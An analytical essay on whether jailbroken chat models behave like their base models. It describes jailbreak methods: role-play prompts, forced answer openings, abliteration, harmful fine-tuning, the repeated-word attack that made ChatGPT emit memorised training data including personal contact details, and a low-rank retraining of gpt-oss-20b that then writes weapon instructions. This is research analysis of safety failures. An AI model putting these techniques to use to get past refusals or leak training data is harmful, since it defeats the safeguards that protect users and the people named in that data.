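# Do jailbroken chat models behave like their base models or like something new?

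## Base models, chat models and what a jailbreak could bring back

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train the models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Post-training turns the base model into a chat model, which answers as a helpful assistant and refuses some requests. A jailbreak is any input, or any change to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), that makes a chat model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse.

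Post-training supplied most of the refusals, so a jailbreak might undo post-training and bring back the base model. It might instead leave the same polite assistant without its refusals, produce a different character, or produce an assistant that works badly. Telling these outcomes apart takes care, partly because the base model's behavior is hard to define.

### From continuing text to answering requests

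During pretraining, the model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of unlabelled text, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. One openly published collection, Dolma, contains three trillion tokens, 85.3 per cent of them from the web archive Common Crawl, according to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026). Predicting such text well requires more than grammar. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that continuing a worked multiplication requires arithmetic, and that continuing a story about two colleagues competing for the same job requires some model of what each of them knows and wants.

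Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which keeps the next-token objective but replaces the web pages with requests paired with good answers. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, used roughly 13,000 of these pairs. The next stage is training by reward. People rank several answers to the same request, a second network learns to predict their rankings, and the language model is trained to produce answers that this network scores highly. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score if the model drifts too far from a reference model, normally the model as it was at the start of this stage.

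The effect appears even with harmless requests. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might continue with similar requests about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because on a web page such a line could well be part of a list. InstructGPT answered, in part, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

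After post-training, a chat model can still produce base-like text without any attack. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a user's turn, it didn't write a poem. It closed the quotation mark and continued with the metadata of a programming notebook, as if the request had been a string in a file.

Post-training still affects what a chat model writes outside the chat format. The same researchers wrote a user's message that assigned a pleasant task to one side of a coin and a harmful task to the other, and let the model write the result of the toss. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the side with the pleasant task a probability of 88 per cent and the other side 1 per cent. Across fifty variants of the test, its base model typically stayed near even odds. A chat model outside its usual format therefore writes much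 like its base model, but not identically.

A base model can also act as an assistant. Before post-training became standard, researchers made rudimentary assistants by placing sample conversations before the user's question; Askell and colleagues used fourteen in 2021. Anyone who claims that a jailbroken model "behaves like the base model" therefore has to specify the base model's prompt.

### Prompts, forced openings and changed weights

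In most jailbreaks, the attacker changes only the user's message. They may add a role to play, an instruction not to use common refusal phrases, or a meaningless string found by automated search, or they may encode the request in a way that safety training did not cover. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) tested prompt attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, and got on-topic answers to all 32 requests in a set drawn from the developers' safety testing. They had no base models for comparison.

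Their two explanations suggest different pictures of a jailbroken model. The first is that safety training covers less ground than pretraining did, so a model can understand and follow an encoded request without triggering a refusal. Such a model seems like an ordinary assistant with a gap in its safety training. The second is that the model's training objectives conflict. Pretraining makes a model much more likely to continue an answer it has begun than to reverse abruptly, so the base model's habits seem to override the assistant's.

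Forced openings exploit that conflict. The attacker writes the first words of the assistant's answer, and the model continues from there. Wei and colleagues used a weaker version, a prompt that asks for a particular opening. When they replaced that opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped producing the restricted material. They attribute this to pretraining text, in which a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes. Marks and colleagues describe nearly the same mechanism as an inference about character, in which a compliant opening makes it most likely that the Assistant is complying. The attack's success rate can't show which of these two different theories is right, because the attack fits both.

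The remaining jailbreaks change the model's weights, either through further training on examples of compliance or through a direct edit. One such edit, abliteration, prevents internal activity along the model's "refusal direction". The strength of that activity largely determines whether the model refuses. These attacks require access to the weights or to a service that lets customers train the model further.

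Prompts and forced openings don't change the model's weights, so all of post-training is still in the network, and any base-like behaviour must be something the chat model could already produce. Further training could in principle undo post-training permanently. A narrow edit seems unlikely to do so, because it targets one behaviour, while supervised fine-tuning typically adjusts all of the model's parameters.

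### Four accounts of a jailbroken model

On the reversion account, post-training is a thin layer over the base model, and a jailbreak removes that layer. On the subtraction account, a jailbreak removes only the refusals. Marks and colleagues suggest that training a model never to produce sexual content might be like adding a content filter to a simulator. This analogy fits the subtraction account, because turning off the filter would leave the simulation itself unchanged.

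The persona account starts from the main thesis of Marks and colleagues, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, a jailbreak moves the model to a different character. The impairment account holds that the Assistant is still there but malfunctioning. Marks and colleagues favour a similar account for meaningless attack strings, because such a string is not evidence that the Assistant has become more willing to comply. They suggest that the string exploits a bug in the network, and compare the result to a story whose author is drunk.

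If each account were the whole truth, a jailbroken model should look roughly like this:

| Account | Manner | Variety of output | Refusal rate | Ability | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Continues the prompt as a document; may never answer it | Rises to the base model's level | Falls to the base model's rate | Knowledge intact, but harder to reach with a plain request | Close to the base model's on the same text |
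| Subtraction | The assistant's usual tone and layout | Stays narrow | Falls close to zero | Unchanged | Close to the chat model's, except where refusal is involved |
| Persona | A consistent other character, including on unrelated questions | Depends on the character, but hangs together | Depends on the character | Whatever the character would show | Shifted along directions that encode character |
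| Impairment | The assistant's tone with errors, contradictions or broken text | Erratic | Patchy | Falls, on harmless tasks too | Unlike either model's on ordinary text |

Refusal rate is the easiest column to measure but the least useful for telling the four accounts apart, since all of them allow it to drop. Even under the reversion account it need not drop to zero, because some base models also refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues sorted answers into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They did not grade quality, remarking only that jailbroken answers often looked informative and accurate. If that impression is right, it is evidence against severe impairment but does little to distinguish the other accounts.

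The manner and variety of a model's answers are more useful for telling reversion from subtraction. Telling subtraction from persona requires questions unrelated to the forbidden request, because an assistant that has only lost its refusals should answer them exactly as it did before. More than one account can apply to the same case. An odd string might work by impairing the model for the first few words, after which the model continues in character, which is roughly how Marks and colleagues explain it.

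### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Reversion builds on an older idea, that a chat model's abilities come mostly from pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT's training as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and alignment only teaches it which "subdistribution of formats", out of the many it has already learned, to use when talking to people.

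"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers, with no reward training. Human judges rated its answers as good as or better than GPT-4's on 43 per cent of 300 test prompts. Only 13 of the training examples showed a full or partial refusal, but the model responded safely to 80 per cent of 30 sensitive test prompts, though to just 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. Since 13 examples can produce most of this safe behaviour, it may well be easy to remove.

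The strong form of the hypothesis has not held up well. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found that a handful of examples is enough to set a model's style, but that scores in mathematics and multi-step reasoning keep improving as examples are added. They call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reports giving a base model only the shallow part of what alignment had taught its chat counterpart. This was enough for safe and non-toxic answers, but the base model still trailed the chat model in school mathematics and truthfulness.

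Some of the dispute was over words, since nobody had defined knowledge or capability. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replace those terms with task complexity, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on a task using a given model's weights. The true minimum is uncomputable, so they measured upper bounds for models from the SmolLM3 and Olmo3 families on mathematics, translation and instruction following. Base models made strong scores possible, but reaching their best scores typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores.

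This explains the "harder to reach" entry in the reversion row. If a jailbreak restored the base model, the model would keep its knowledge, but a one-line request would often fail to elicit it. A jailbroken model that answers a plain question promptly and well is still benefiting from post-training.

The hypothesis is also weaker support for reversion than it first appears, because it concerns where a model's abilities came from. It is compatible with subtraction, in which a jailbreak removes the refusals but leaves the rest of the learned format in place. Reversion requires the jailbreak to remove that format too. If anything, the finding that shallow changes suffice for safety but not for mathematics favors subtraction, because it suggests that refusal can be removed separately.

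### Four yardsticks

Researchers compare models by their behaviour, next-token distributions, activations and weights. Anyone with a chat window can sample a model's behaviour, meaning the text it writes. The other three generally require more access. Any comparison with the base model also requires the base model itself, which only the developer has for most commercial systems.

The next-token distribution is the full set of probabilities behind each word. It holds more information than the text, since two models can write the same word with very different confidence. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions P and Q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

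KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over every possible next token x. The result is zero when the distributions are identical, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose a harmful request has just ended. The chat model gives "I" (as in "I can't help with that") a probability of 0.98, "Sure" 0.01 and everything else together 0.01. The base model gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. Then:

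KL(chat‖base) = 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.3) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.2) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 1.160 − 0.030 − 0.039 ≈ 1.09 nats

Nearly all of this divergence comes from the one word on which the chat model is confident. The order of the two models matters, and KL(base‖chat) is about 2.20 nats because the base model puts half its probability where the chat model puts a hundredth. The penalty for drift in reward training is also a KL divergence, with the model in training as P and the reference model as Q.

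In the same example, an invented jailbreak moves the probabilities to 0.02 for "I", 0.97 for "Sure" and 0.01 for the rest. The jailbroken model is then 4.36 nats from the chat model and 1.44 from the base model. Reporting only that it is closer to the base model than to the chat model would be correct but misleading, because the chat model was 1.09 nats from the base model and the jailbreak increased that distance. Testing whether a jailbreak returns a model to its base behavior therefore requires all three distances.

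Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, use the same distributions to measure how varied a model's output is. Their measure, the branching factor, is the exponential of the average entropy per token, which amounts to the number of plausible next tokens. Across base and chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and by up to a factor of ten at the start of an answer (from 12 to 1.2). This narrowing can make models worse at some tasks. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* cites work by West and Potts in which base models beat their aligned versions at generating random numbers and at games that reward unpredictability.

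On such tasks, according to *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026), the aligned models collapse onto particular, biased outputs. A return of variety could therefore suggest reversion to the base model, but two of Yang and colleagues' other experiments complicate that inference. In one, Llama-3-70B, a base model, wrote most of each answer, and a small chat model supplied a single word wherever the base model's best guess had a low probability. Those few words sharply narrowed the base model's output. A forced opening in an assistant's style could do the same, so low variety after such an attack doesn't rule out reversion. A fair comparison would give the base model the same opening. In the other experiment, Yang and colleagues replaced part of the preceding text with random tokens, and the branching factor jumped in both base and chat models. A meaningless attack string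 might therefore raise variety without restoring the base model's behavior.

Activations are the numbers a network computes while making a prediction. Researchers look in them for directions that correspond to refusal or to character, or fit a linear probe, a simple regression that predicts some property of the text or the answer from the activations. One such direction, the Assistant Axis, also exists in base models. Base and chat models have much in common in their activations. Marks and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which fewer than 1 per cent of the features studied were specific to the chat model. Such features often concern refusal or the chat format. If a jailbroken model's activations resemble the base model's, the resemblance may therefore only reflect what the base, chat and jailbroken models all share.

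The most literal test of whether a jailbreak returns a chat model to its base model is to compare their weights. The two models normally have the same architecture, so researchers can subtract one set of weights from the other and check whether an attack moves the chat model back along that difference. The test doesn't apply to prompts and forced openings, because they don't change the weights.

### Two warnings about the word "base"

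Some authors use "base model" for whatever model they started from, even if it is a finished assistant. *Absolute Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, lists Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct among its "base model variants", although "Instruct" means the model has been post-trained. Barolo defines the term strictly but then, in a footnote, describes ChatGPT as an app built around "a base GPT model (like GPT-5)". In a jailbreak study, this loose usage can reverse the finding. The statement "the attacked model stays close to the base model" supports reversion if "base" means the pretrained model, but it supports subtraction if "base" means the chat model before the attack.

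The other problem is that recent base models have already been trained on chatbot transcripts, which are now all over the web, and some developers add more on purpose. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) notes that the pretraining data for Qwen2.5, a model family from Alibaba, mixed web text with questions and answers written by earlier Qwen chat models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model because nobody can rule out that Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. Developers also filter web text before training on it, so a base model may lack material it would have learned from unfiltered text.

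In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to several base models without chat formatting, and had another model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 base models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and the researchers call it a "nearly pure" base model.

The prompt format also changed measured ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, 23.8 per cent when four worked examples came before it, and 0.0 per cent with a template that set up a conversation between a user and an assistant. A jailbroken model could therefore look better or worse than its base model depending on which of the three formats a researcher chose.

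*FineInstructions* (2026) goes beyond mixing and pretrains 1.8-billion-parameter models entirely on instructions and answers. Reversion and subtraction predict almost the same style of response for such a model, because the base model already answers questions. The predictions differ most when the base model had little instruction data in its pretraining text. If a jailbroken version of DeepSeek-V3 stopped answering and began continuing its prompts, it would be hard to explain as an assistant without refusals. A jailbroken Qwen2.5 that answers politely could fit either account.

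## Getting pretraining text back out of ChatGPT and gpt-oss

Most jailbreak studies count how often a model answers harmful requests, but two projects tried to bring out base-model behaviour. In 2023, a group of security researchers got ChatGPT to stop conversing and output web text it had memorised in pretraining. In 2025, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, retrained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to continue whatever text it receives. The reversion account should be most likely to hold in these two cases.

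### Repeating a word until the conversation ends

Language models memorise some of their pretraining text word for word, and a base model will recite parts of it without any trick. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues first tried simple prompting on gpt-3.5-turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They asked it to copy a few random tokens from Wikipedia and continue. Of the 50 million tokens it produced, 0.02 per cent belonged to memorised passages, a smaller share than for any base model they tested.

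The researchers then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It typically wrote the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Memorised passages appeared about 150 times as often as before, making up roughly 3 per cent of tokens. The team spent $200 and collected more than 10,000 different passages, including the whole of Poe's "The Raven", some JavaScript and the contact details of dozens of people. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

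OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers checked outputs against nine terabytes of text merged from four public pretraining collections. They counted a passage as memorised only if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. To choose that length, they looked for accidental overlaps with news articles too recent to be in the data. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure for safety. They also excluded low-entropy matches such as lists of numbers. This method rarely counts a coincidence as memorisation, but it misses any of OpenAI's training text that the four collections lack. The researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs and found 150 online, compared with 70 in their own collection.

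Nasr and colleagues describe the diverged text as "often nonsensical" but don't say how much of it was nonsense. We can't work this out from the 344 outputs they could not find online, because some may be readable new prose and others may be training text that Google does not index. Most of what the model wrote was not recitation, but that alone is not evidence against reversion to base-model behaviour, since the open base models in the study recited at most 1.4 per cent of the time.

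According to the paper's summary, ChatGPT began to "behave like a base language model" and emitted training data three times as often as "the base model". But the model used for that comparison was gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which is not conversational but has been through instruction training, and which the same paper elsewhere calls "still aligned". OpenAI never released the real base model. The factor of three is also uncertain because it depends on a rate of 0.85 per cent for the instruct model. A smaller, later sample in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) put that rate at 2.48 per cent, close to ChatGPT's rate under the repeated-word prompt.

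In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages it had recited and asked for the rest. It supplied the exact ending in 3.5 per cent of cases. The instruct model did so in 75 per cent, although nobody had extracted these passages from it. Since OpenAI probably fine-tuned the two models on different data, the text both can reproduce almost certainly comes from pretraining. Post-training left the memorised text in ChatGPT but made the model very unlikely to reproduce it, even passages it had already recited in full.

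### Why repetition makes a model diverge

Nasr and colleagues suspected that a repeated word acts like an end-of-document marker. Developers pack several documents into one pretraining example, separated by a special marker, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. OpenAI's interface stops users from typing this marker. In the base model LLaMA 7B, the team found that as a token is repeated many times, its attention queries in the final layer come to resemble those of the marker that opens a text. If ChatGPT does something similar, it would ignore the conversation and write as if starting a new document.

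Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced the fault to particular neurons. A model uses earlier text through components called attention heads. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it. The weights must add up to one, so the head has to put weight somewhere even when none of those tokens has useful information. Models learn to put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

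In Llama 2, the attention sink forms in two steps. Heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so it attends only to itself, which gives it a distinctive representation that identifies it as first. In the next layer, one or two neurons respond to that representation by writing very large values into it, and these values cause heads in later layers to attend to the first token.

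The trouble is that a long run of identical tokens looks, to the first layer, like a single token on its own. Yona and colleagues prove a version of this for a whole transformer, the type of network behind these models. For one head, the argument is short. Suppose k ordinary tokens come before n copies of a word, and the head's raw scores all lie between −B and B. The ordinary tokens' combined share of the attention is then

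share ≤ k · e^(2B) / n

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If there are five ordinary tokens and every score is equal, their share is 9 per cent after 50 copies and 1 per cent after 500. Each copy contributes exactly the same vector to the average, because these models use position only to compute the scores. So the average approaches that one vector, which is what the head would output for the word alone at the start of a text.

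The later copies therefore get the mark meant for the first token, which activates the same neurons and turns the copies into attention sinks. Attention to the repeated words becomes abnormally high, and the model stops doing the task. Switching the neurons off reduced the outsized values for both the first token and the repeats. A patch that held one neuron at its normal level kept a LLaMA model repeating its word as instructed and changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

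This would also explain why only single-token words made the model diverge in the ChatGPT results. When a word is split into two tokens, the average settles on a blend of two vectors, which doesn't match any single token. In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the probability of one more repetition fell from 90 per cent to below 0.1 per cent after about 250 repeats of a one-token word. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99 per cent through several thousand repeats.

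Yona and colleagues studied LLaMA and Mistral models, not ChatGPT, and some words in Llama 2 don't create sinks however often they recur. More importantly, they don't explain how divergence leads to recitation, and write that the way sinks lead to leaked training data "remains unclear". Their main example comes from Pythia-12b, a base model with public training data. It wrote a passage about 3D printing that only paraphrases a page it was trained on, so the passage would fail the 50-token test.

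### Base models diverge too

This mechanism does not involve refusal or the assistant character. Base models (LLaMA-1 and Llama 2) and instruction-tuned ones (Llama 3 and Mistral) have the same kind of sink neurons. In the 2025 paper, Nasr and colleagues tried the repeated word on 12 open models that were only pretrained and so had no post-training to undo. All 12 diverged at least some of the time, OPT 1.3B in 32.3 per cent of attempts and Pythia 1.4B in 85.3 per cent. Losing track of a repeated word is therefore a malfunction that base and chat models share, and so far the impairment account describes it best.

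The case for reversion has to depend on what ChatGPT wrote after diverging, and it was unusual in how often it produced memorised text. The Pythia models did so in fewer than 0.05 per cent of cases after diverging, and LLaMA 65B in fewer than 0.14 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a chat model, diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts, but only 0.35 per cent of the tokens that followed were training data, from 23 documents. The attack did not work on GPT-4, and it no longer works on ChatGPT. Nasr and colleagues guess that OpenAI had trained gpt-3.5-turbo on the same text many times, which is known to increase memorisation.

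A base model given the same prompt mostly doesn't do what ChatGPT did. If the end-of-document theory is right, a base model with an empty prompt may be a closer comparison. On that theory, the attack makes the model stop responding to its context, including the chat format that prompts it to act as the assistant. Diverged ChatGPT could then be in much the same position as Claude Opus 4.6 when it received a request without the usual formatting. Its text would be base-like because nothing it is responding to calls for an assistant.

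### Retraining a chat model to continue documents

Nasr and colleagues tried to recover pretraining text more directly by fine-tuning chat models to respond to the first few words of a document with the full document. One version was trained on documents from a public pretraining collection, and another on passages already extracted from ChatGPT. The researchers then prompted each model with random snippets of Wikipedia and counted the memorised tokens it produced, excluding any text from the fine-tuning data. For Llama 2, they could also test the original base model, which was impossible for OpenAI's models.

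Percentage of output tokens in memorised passages:

| Model | Base model | Chat model | Retrained on ordinary documents | Retrained on extracted passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.11 | 0.0 | 0.12 | 1.44 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 0.08 | 4.27 | 16.87 |
| GPT-4 | not public | 0.60 | 4.8 | 11.35 |

All three Llama 2 chat models went from reproducing no memorised text to reproducing some, but less than their base models. The 70B model reached about a third of its base model's rate with the extracted passages and 3 per cent with ordinary documents. Nasr and colleagues take the gap as a hint that stronger attacks could recover more. Post-training might also have overwritten some of the memorised text, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

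The GPT-3.5 row is harder to explain as reversion to the base model. A model restored to its base distribution should recite at the base model's rate, whichever examples were used to retrain it. Here the choice of examples changed the rate fourfold, and the higher rate is nearly seven times the instruct model's. Retraining on recited passages seems to have taught the model to recite. But the attack clearly did restore access to memorised text. Given the start of passages that ChatGPT was already known to have memorised, and that were not in the retraining data, the retrained model produced the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75 per cent of them.

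### gpt-oss-20b-base

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on August 5, 2025, with downloadable weights and post-training already applied. In the model card, *gpt-oss*, OpenAI warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals. Morris wanted to remove the assistant altogether. VentureBeat (2025) reported that prompts did not work, and that a conversation with John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, led him to another approach. If most of what the model learned in pretraining is still in its weights, a very small change might bring back the old behaviour.

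He used a low-rank update, which leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A 3,000 by 3,000 matrix has nine million entries, but if B has ten columns and A has ten rows, the update needs only 60,000 numbers. It can shift the model's behaviour along a few directions but can store little new knowledge. Morris trained such updates on a sample of ordinary web pages. According to his model card for *gpt-oss-20b-base*, published under the username jxm, they total 60 million parameters, or 0.3 per cent of the model's 21 billion.

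The resulting model continues text. Asked for the capital of France, it continued with other quiz questions, about the president of Peru and the number of ounces in a pound. It continued a greeting as a reader's comment on an article about Florida's cannabis industry. Given the first line of "Jabberwocky", it got most of the first verse right, but ended it with "outgimbling" instead of Carroll's "outgrabe" and then made up more lines. In a short test, Morris also got verbatim passages from three of the six books he tried. The model will write things that gpt-oss-20b refuses to, such as instructions for building a weapon.

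When he announced the model, Morris said he had "basically reversed the alignment part" of training. After critics objected, he clarified that he had not recovered the original weights. VentureBeat quotes him as claiming to have recovered the base model's "*distribution* with some error".

Even the weaker claim is hard to assess. OpenAI has not released the original base model, so the size of the "error" is unknown. A language model trained on web pages will continue web pages whether or not it resembles the model OpenAI had before post-training, and any competent one would write text like the quiz and the reader's comment.

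The books are better evidence, but only that the model retained text from pretraining and can still produce it. An update this small, trained on a sample of web pages, could hardly have taught the model long passages from several books, so it must have memorised them already. But the GPT-3.5 experiments found that memorised text also survives in chat models that behave nothing like base models, so reciting three books doesn't show that the probabilities of all other text returned to the base model's values.

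The model also keeps some assistant habits. It sometimes answers as a polite chatbot when the prompt looks like a transcript between a human and an assistant, but this is weak evidence either way, since a true base model might do the same. Stronger evidence is that the model can still reason through a problem in gpt-oss's own chat format, where jxm expects only somewhat worse performance. Models normally learn such a format, and learn to reason step by step inside it, in post-training. So most of OpenAI's post-training is apparently still in the network, and the update has changed what the model does when the format is missing.

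### Resistance and rebound

Why should so small an update go so far? Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that further fine-tuning tends to pull them back towards pretraining. Their theory treats a language model as a compressor, because text that a model predicts well can be stored in fewer bits. A model that has to compress a huge pretraining set and a small alignment set will favour the huge one. When new training data disturbs it, the loss of fit on each set is inversely proportional to that set's size:

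|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ≈ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment sets, and each ΔKL is the change in KL divergence between the model and the corresponding set. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer one stretches further. If the pretraining set is 10,000 times larger, the model drifts 10,000 times as far from its alignment data as from its pretraining data. The derivation assumes that the model compresses all the data jointly, including the new data. Real fine-tuning happens in sequence, without the earlier data, so the formula is better read as a motivation for the experiments than as a prediction about any particular model.

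The first experiment tests "resistance", a model's tendency to keep its original distribution. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B), saved each at three successive points, and collected answers from every saved version. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers (forward alignment) and later versions on earlier versions' answers (inverse alignment). Inverse alignment gave the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets. The gap ranged from substantial (0.2268 against 0.3229) to almost nothing (0.1719 against 0.1721).

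The result was the same in all twenty-seven cases, but the target was always an earlier stage of fine-tuning, never the pretrained model. Loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, so part of the gap could arise because the earlier versions wrote text that was easier to imitate.

The second experiment tests "rebound", the idea that a model pushed further from pretraining returns to it faster. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe answers to sensitive questions. They then trained the models on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more good examples began with better scores, but lost them faster and ended up worse. The scores fell steeply, then levelled off. The researchers attribute the fall to rebound and the levelling-off to resistance once the model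 is close to its pretrained state. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more text.

"Close to its pretrained state" is an inference, however. The scores measured how positive the reviews were and how safe the answers were, and nobody measured how close the models were to their base models. A model trained on unsafe answers will learn to give them, and its score will then level off, regardless of how the base model behaves. Larger and longer-trained models may just learn any new behavior faster. Training the same models on a third style, unrelated to both the alignment data and pretraining, would help show whether they return readily to their pretrained behavior or just learn quickly.

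The practical finding still holds despite this criticism. A few hundred contrary examples can undo the effect of thousands, and extra safety training of the same kind did not protect these models. That is consistent with Morris's experience with a small update, but it is equally consistent with subtraction, because an assistant that has learned to give unsafe answers still answers questions.

### Reciting text and complying with requests

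A model that complies with a harmful request is still behaving as an assistant, because it has to read the request, work out what the user wants and write something that meets the need. When ChatGPT drifted from repeating a word into producing a website's terms of service, it was no longer answering the user. An automated toxicity scorer flagged 133 of the diverged outputs in the 2025 study, but no user had asked for that material or could have steered the model towards it.

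Nasr and colleagues observe that earlier jailbreaks, whether by prompt or by fine-tuning, had produced harmful content but no training data. If jailbreaks that produce harmful content always made models output training data too, researchers should have seen some of it. But the observation is based on published work, and few people studying harmful answers would have checked them against nine terabytes of web text.

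Reciting pretraining text can also be a form of compliance. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) concludes from experiments in August and September 2025 that copyrighted training text can still be extracted from commercial models despite their safeguards. GPT-4.1 was the hardest to extract text from in the examples given. It took far more attempts, 20 times as many in one case, and eventually refused to continue, with a recall of 4.0 per cent in one example. A model that recites part of a book and then refuses to go on is still behaving as an assistant, though the attacker has temporarily got past its refusals.

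The same passage of a novel can therefore come from an assistant complying with a request or from a model that is only continuing text, and readers can't tell which from the passage alone. Morris's model will write weapon instructions, as a jailbroken assistant might, but it writes them as a continuation of the prompt, and it may follow a plain question with more questions. Users can ask a jailbroken assistant for a particular answer directly, but with Morris's model it works better to write the beginning of a document likely to contain the answer, which is how people used GPT-3 before post-training.

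## Comparing chat and base models token by token

Recited web text is weak evidence about the rest of a model's behaviour, because memorised passages can survive almost any later training. If a developer has published both a base model and its chat version, researchers can run the same text through both and compare their next-token distributions at every position. On harmful requests, the two differ mostly in the first few tokens of the answer. This is weaker evidence for the reversion account than it seems, even though it suggests that a chat model should behave like its base model once an attacker gets past those tokens.

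### Which tokens post-training changes

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable token. They then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token, given the same request and the answer up to that point. The base model ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first and 92.2 per cent in its top three. Two other pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

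The chat and base models differed mostly on stylistic tokens, such as "Thank", "However" and the words that open a list, and on words of apology and refusal. When the chat model chose a factual word, such as the name of a dog breed, it was usually the base model's first choice too. The models also differed less later in the answer.

Two models can agree on most single tokens and still give different answers. If agreement at each position were independent, a base model generating its own answer would match the chat model for ten tokens in a row only about 8 per cent of the time (0.777¹⁰). In this experiment, the base model instead predicted each token from the chat model's answer up to that point. Lin and colleagues note that base models generating on their own tend to repeat the question or invent new ones.

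*Sparse but Critical* (2026) finds that newer models, trained by reward to reason, also show almost no divergence from their base model, Qwen2.5-32B, at the vast majority of tokens. Where the models did diverge, most of the trained model's preferred tokens already ranked high in the base model. A few changed tokens can still redirect a long solution. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability may be less superficial than earlier token comparisons suggested.

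### The opening of a harmful answer

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, made the comparison on harmful requests. They took the 330 requests in HEx-PHI, a benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse, and had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each. They then fed these requests and answers to the chat and pretrained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and computed the KL divergence at each position k:

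D(k) = KL( π_chat(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_base(· | x, y_<k) )

Here x is the request, y_<k is the part of the harmful answer before position k, and π is a model's next-token distribution. In both families, D(k) was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment.

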